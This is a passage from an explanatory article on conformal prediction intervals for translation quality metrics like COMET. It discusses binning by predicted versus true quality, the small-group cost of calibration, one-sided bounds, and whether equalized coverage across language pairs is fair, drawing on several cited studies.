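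Zerva and Martins suspect the correction fell short because they had to sort calibration and test translations differently. They binned the calibration set by human rating, with at least 200 examples in each bin. A new translation has no human rating yet, so they put each test translation in the bin whose average human rating was closest to its predicted score. A bad translation with a high predicted score therefore got a multiplier meant for good translations.

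In the published version, Zerva and Martins group translations by predicted quality throughout. The metric produces this score for both calibration and test translations, so every translation goes into the right bin and the guarantee applies. They still report "below 50%" at −1.5, but now for predicted instead of human-rated quality. The two groupings contain different translations, so an identical result would be a coincidence, and the figure may be left over from the preprint.

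The new grouping shows that intervals are reliable among translations with similar predicted scores, but not whether they are reliable among translations that are actually bad. If a human would rate 50 of 1,000 high-scoring translations very low, the intervals could miss all 50 of those ratings and 50 others, and coverage in this bin would still be 90%. The 50 misses on bad translations would matter most to a company that publishes high-scoring translations without a human check.

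Low coverage at extreme human ratings is common in conformal prediction. Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026), in *pintervals*, note that standard methods often cover too few of the rare outcomes and too many of the common ones. A metric's predictions usually vary less than the ratings do, so a very low rating tends to be well below its prediction. A group of translations chosen for their low ratings therefore includes many of the metric's largest errors, as well as some translations that the annotator rated too harshly.

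There is a way to guarantee coverage by true quality. Vovk proved that separate calibration also works for categories that depend on the unknown outcome, provided that one tests each possible outcome against its own category. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the procedure for classification, and Randahl and colleagues for numerical outcomes. Applied to translation, it would take every candidate rating y, find the quality bin b to which y belongs, and keep y if

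|y − ŷ(x)| / δ(x) ≤ q̂_b

If the true rating is in the lowest bin, for example, the procedure compares it with the multiplier calculated from other translations that humans rated that low. Coverage is then at least 90% in every bin, and nobody has to guess the bin beforehand.

This procedure would probably widen the intervals. Suppose the multiplier is 3 for ratings below −1 and 1 for all others. For a translation with a predicted rating of 0.2 and a heuristic of 0.6, the procedure keeps the ratings from −0.4 to 0.8, and also those from −1.6 to −1, where the multiplier is larger. Joining the two ranges gives one interval from −1.6 to 0.8, twice as wide as the first range. Joining ranges can also push coverage above the target, as Randahl and colleagues point out. Zerva and Martins don't try this procedure. Trying it might show that COMET can seldom rule out a bad translation, which would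 be useful to know even if the intervals were too wide for much else.

### The cost of small groups

Splitting the calibration set leaves fewer examples for each multiplier, so the coverage that a user actually gets varies more. For independent draws without ties, Angelopoulos and Bates give its distribution as

coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. At a 90% target, the standard deviation of the true coverage is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 calibration examples, 2 points with 200 and 3 points with 100. So a bin of the minimum size in the published version could easily have a true coverage of 87% or 93%.

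Dividing the usual 1,000 examples equally among 16 language pairs leaves about 62 for each and raises the standard deviation of coverage to 3.7 points. The worst of the 16 pairs would then typically have coverage of around 84%, just by chance. Making each pair's multiplier as precise as the single multiplier would take 16,000 rated translations, 1,000 per pair.

Balancing coverage by language pair does not ensure balance between good and bad translations within a pair. Grouping by both attributes makes the shortage of rated translations worse, because sixteen pairs with five quality levels each make 80 groups, which would need 8,000 rated translations for just 100 per group. Randahl and colleagues describe one compromise, which is to pool groups whose non-conformity scores have similar distributions and compute one multiplier for each pool. This guarantees coverage for the pool, and the coverage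 gap for any single group stays small if the groups are similar.

Measured group coverage is also noisy because the test set is finite, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) notes. With 100 test translations in a group, chance alone moves the measured coverage by about 3 points, so a result of 87% doesn't establish that the intervals are too narrow.

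Zerva and Martins advise users to check first which attributes show uneven coverage and to recalibrate only for those. Where coverage was already close to 90% in every bin, separate multipliers did not help significantly and sometimes lowered coverage slightly. By this rule, someone using dropout with COMET would compute separate multipliers for language pairs or predicted quality, but not for sentence length.

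## Is equal coverage across languages fair?

Zerva and Martins present separate multipliers as a way to "ensure fairness" across attributes such as language. They mean that 90% intervals should contain the true quality score 90% of the time for every group. They don't require COMET to score every language equally well, or the translations to be equally good.

Zerva and Martins group translations by language pair and kind of sentence, so uneven coverage affects people only through the translations they rely on. If Tamil–English intervals are too narrow, an English reader may trust a bad translation, and a Tamil writer may be misquoted.

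The standardised ratings limit the claim further, because a 0 is the annotator's own average. If an annotator rates only Tamil–English and most of those translations are poor, their 0 means a poor translation, while a 0 from someone who rates only German–English may mean a good one. A company that publishes everything above 0 could then publish worse translations from Tamil than from German, even with equal coverage.

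### The argument for equal coverage

In *With Malice Towards None* (2019), Romano, Barber and colleagues proposed equalized coverage for predictions about people. One of their examples is a college that predicts applicants' future grades. The model may be less accurate for one group, perhaps because its training data included fewer students from that group. If the intervals have 90% coverage in every group, the group with less accurate predictions gets wider intervals, so admissions officers can see the greater uncertainty that a single predicted grade would hide.

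Many other fairness standards restrict decisions, such as by requiring a bank to approve loans at the same rate in every group. These standards often conflict, and the right one depends on the context. Romano and colleagues therefore separate the prediction from the decision. Equalized coverage makes the information equally reliable for every group and leaves the decision to the people who use that information.

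They tested the idea on survey data from 15,656 people in the United States, predicting how much each person used medical services. The table compares one calibration for everyone with a separate calibration for each group. Each cell gives the figure for non-white people, then for white people.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed width, one calibration | 92.0% / 87.1% | 2.91 / 2.91 |
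| Fixed width per group, separate calibration | 90.4% / 90.2% | 2.74 / 3.15 |
| Quantile regression, one calibration | 90.5% / 89.4% | 2.53 / 3.08 |
| Quantile regression, separate calibration | 90.2% / 90.1% | 2.53 / 3.10 |

Outcomes for white people were harder to predict here. When everyone's intervals had the same width, white people had too little coverage, and calibrating each group separately fixed this by widening their intervals. With quantile regression, coverage was already almost equal, so separate calibration changed little. The size of the correction depends on how well the uncertainty heuristic already reflects each group's errors.

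### Which misses matter when translations skip review

Giving each language pair its own multiplier mostly moves misses, or ratings outside their intervals, from one pair to another. With dropout on COMET, a separate multiplier raised coverage for Tamil–English from 80.9% to 90.1%, which lowers the number of misses per 1,000 translations from 191 to 99. For English–Chinese, where coverage had been too high, misses rise from 17 to 110.

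For the company that publishes a translation without review if its whole interval lies above 0, the dangerous misses are ratings below the interval, because some of those translations are bad and no editor will see them. A rating above the interval does no harm, since the translation is better than expected. Zerva and Martins don't report how many misses fall on each side, and the guarantee doesn't control this, so all 99 of the remaining Tamil–English misses could lie below their intervals.

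A one-sided bound controls this directly. The non-conformity score becomes

s = (ŷ(x) − y) / δ(x)

without the absolute value, so it is large only when the metric scored a translation too high. The multiplier q̂ is the same quantile as before, and the lower bound is ŷ(x) − q̂δ(x). At least 90% of ratings then lie at or above their bounds, on average. Romano and colleagues prove such a guarantee for each end of an interval separately, within every group.

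A one-sided bound can also let a company publish more translations. Suppose a metric's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, and it predicts a rating of 0.4. The lower end of a two-sided 90% interval is 1.64 standard deviations below the prediction, at −0.09, so the translation goes to an editor. A one-sided 90% bound is only 1.28 standard deviations below, at 0.02, so the company publishes it. But 10% of ratings can fall below the one-sided bound, compared with 5% for the two-sided interval. A company can keep the rate at 5% by setting α to 0.05.

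Neither version guarantees 90% coverage among the translations the company publishes. If 200 of 1,000 Tamil–English translations have a lower bound above 0, the guarantee allows about 100 ratings below their bounds, and many of those could be among the 200. The company would have to check a sample of its published translations to estimate how many are.

### Equal coverage among translations of the same quality

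Two groups can have the same overall coverage and still differ among cases with the same true outcome. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression*, found this in salary data. Calibrating separately for men and women gave each group 90% coverage, but among the lowest-paid tenth, coverage was about 65% for men and 55% for women. Zerva and Martins don't test for the equivalent in translation, which would be that intervals miss more often for bad Tamil–English translations than for equally bad German–English ones.

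Wang and colleagues propose a different standard, under which groups must have equal coverage at each value of the outcome:

P(covered | group a, outcome y) = P(covered | outcome y)

Zerva and Martins state as a theorem that language groups can't have both the same overall coverage and the same coverage for each outcome if the mix of outcomes differs between groups and coverage differs between outcomes. That is true when only two outcomes are possible, but not in general. Suppose that in each of two language pairs, coverage is 80% for low ratings, 90% for middling ones and 100% for high ones. If the first pair has 30% low, 40% middling and 30% high ratings, and the second has 20%, 60% and 20%, overall coverage is 90% in both pairs and both standards hold. But this balance would be a coincidence, so the two standards will usually conflict in practice.

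The conflict can be mild. Wang and colleagues built a method that calibrates by group and outcome together. On the salary data, it reduced the average coverage gap between men and women with similar salaries from 5.0 to 3.1 points, but introduced a 1.4-point gap in overall coverage between men and women.

### The cost of wider intervals

The main objection to equalized coverage is that it makes intervals wider, and so less useful, for the groups the metric already handles worst. Each language pair's intervals grow or shrink in proportion to its multiplier. Zerva and Martins report widths only as averages for each method, so they don't show how much wider the Tamil–English intervals became.

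If the ratio of error to δ followed a normal distribution, raising Tamil–English coverage from 80.9% to 90.1% would require intervals roughly 26% wider, and English–Chinese intervals would become about 33% narrower. The real change for Tamil–English is probably larger, because dropout sometimes gives a very small δ and therefore a very large ratio. If Tamil–English intervals started at dropout's average width of 2.63, a 26% increase would make them about 3.3 wide, at least as wide as an interval that ignores the translation.

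An average over all groups can hide how much wider the intervals become for one group. In simulated data from Wang and colleagues, separate calibration raised coverage from 82.8% to 90.1% for a group that made up a tenth of the cases. Average interval width rose by only about 1%, because the group was small and the largest group now needed less coverage.

### Experiments on who benefits

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether equal coverage helps groups equally when people use the predictions. They studied classification, where conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers instead of an interval. A larger set indicates more uncertainty, as a wider interval does.

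They recruited 600 people for three tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, naming an occupation from a short biography, and recognising the emotion in a voice recording. The photographs were grouped by the age of the person shown, and the biographies and recordings by the person's gender. Some participants had no help. Others saw prediction sets with 90% coverage, calibrated either on all groups together or on each group separately, and still others saw sets from a non-conformal method. Each person answered 50 questions, for 30,000 responses in total.

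Cresswell and colleagues measured the benefit to each group by dividing the odds of a correct answer with the sets by the odds without help. They then took the ratio of the largest benefit to the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means that all groups benefited equally.

| Task | Benefit ratio, one calibration | Benefit ratio, separate calibration | Gap in average set size, one calibration | Gap in average set size, separate calibration |
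|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.75 | 3.16 |
| Biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Voices | 1.01 | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

Equalizing coverage made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. For photographs of older people, the prediction sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 8% under a single shared calibration and lowered them by 9% under separate calibration for each group, although neither change was statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues argue that people benefit from small sets, especially those with a single answer, and that separate calibration enlarges the sets for hard groups and shrinks them for easy ones. They recommend equalizing set sizes instead of coverage.

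The consistency across tasks is persuasive, but several of the estimates for individual groups are too noisy to be significant. The benefit ratio compares the two most extreme groups, so chance also inflates it, though this happens with both kinds of calibration.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism to translation in *Beyond Procedure*, naming Zerva and Martins among those who recommend equalized coverage. They replaced the human participants with language models, which are much cheaper, and added a task of predicting a person's income bracket, with groups defined by race. The models answered each question four to eight times with each kind of prediction set, and also without one.

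Liu and colleagues report how much more the most-helped group benefited than the least-helped one. Separate calibration raised this difference from 9.0% to 37.7% for photographs, from 6.9% to 8.1% for biographies and from 10.5% to 79.2% for voices. For income it fell from 19.4% to 17.5%, but this is weak support for equalized coverage because the separately calibrated sets barely improved accuracy. Accuracy was 14.7% without sets, 14.9% with separate calibration and 20.4% with one calibration for all groups. The coverage gap between groups didn't shrink either.

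The biographies result is fragile. When Liu and colleagues averaged over 1,000 random resamples, the two figures were nearly equal, at 9.0% and 9.7%. Their statistical model also adjusts for how often the language model picks an answer from the set. Without this adjustment, the order reversed, with 27.4% for a single calibration and 9.9% for separate calibration. Part of their justification for the adjustment is that the unadjusted result disagrees with the human study, so the adjusted result's agreement with that study is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

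In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested two language models on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic multiple-choice questions, calibrating separately for each language. Coverage was within 0.6 points of the target in every setting. But at 90% coverage, the prediction sets from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, contained 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic. They contained a single answer for 23% of English questions but only 5% of Arabic ones.

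The two groups of questions differ in subject and difficulty, so Mariya doesn't attribute the gap to language. Whatever the cause, someone relying on the Arabic sets would get the same 90% guarantee but much less help choosing an answer.

### Equal coverage or equal width?

These experiments don't settle the matter for translation. Participants had to choose one answer from a list, and a longer list meant more work. An interval around a translation score may instead be used in an automatic rule. Suppose a company publishes a translation if the lower end of its interval is above zero, and otherwise sends it to an editor. A Tamil–English translation has a predicted rating of 0.4 and an interval that extends 0.35 to each side. Its lower end is 0.05, so the company publishes it. If separate calibration makes the interval 26% wider, the lower end drops to −0.04 and the translation goes to an editor.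 Editing costs money and takes time, but it doesn't mislead a reader. If the company has no Tamil editor, though, the reader may get no translation at all.

In the medical survey, intervals of the same width covered 92.0% of one group and only 87.1% of the other. Using equal widths in translation would likewise leave the hardest language pairs with the least reliable intervals. One could avoid this by widening all the intervals until the hardest pair reached 90% coverage, but that would make the German–English intervals less useful without improving the Tamil–English ones.

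The better standard depends on the kind of harm. A company that publishes translations automatically risks trusting bad ones, so it needs reliable coverage in every language pair, particularly at the lower end of the interval. An editor who uses the intervals to decide which translations to fix first is harmed more by uninformative intervals. If nearly every Tamil–English interval runs from very bad to very good, the editor can't prioritise, even if the stated 90% coverage is accurate.

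Romano and colleagues anticipated the objection about width, arguing that wider intervals for one group should prompt people to find out why and then collect more data or improve the model. In their view, truly fair treatment would give every group the same coverage and the same width. For Tamil–English, that would take a more accurate metric or a better uncertainty heuristic, since recalibration alone can only raise coverage by widening the intervals or narrow them by lowering coverage.

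Researchers are still looking for compromises. *Tilted Mondrian* (October 2026) keeps coverage requirements for each group and tries to reduce the remaining disparities within those limits.
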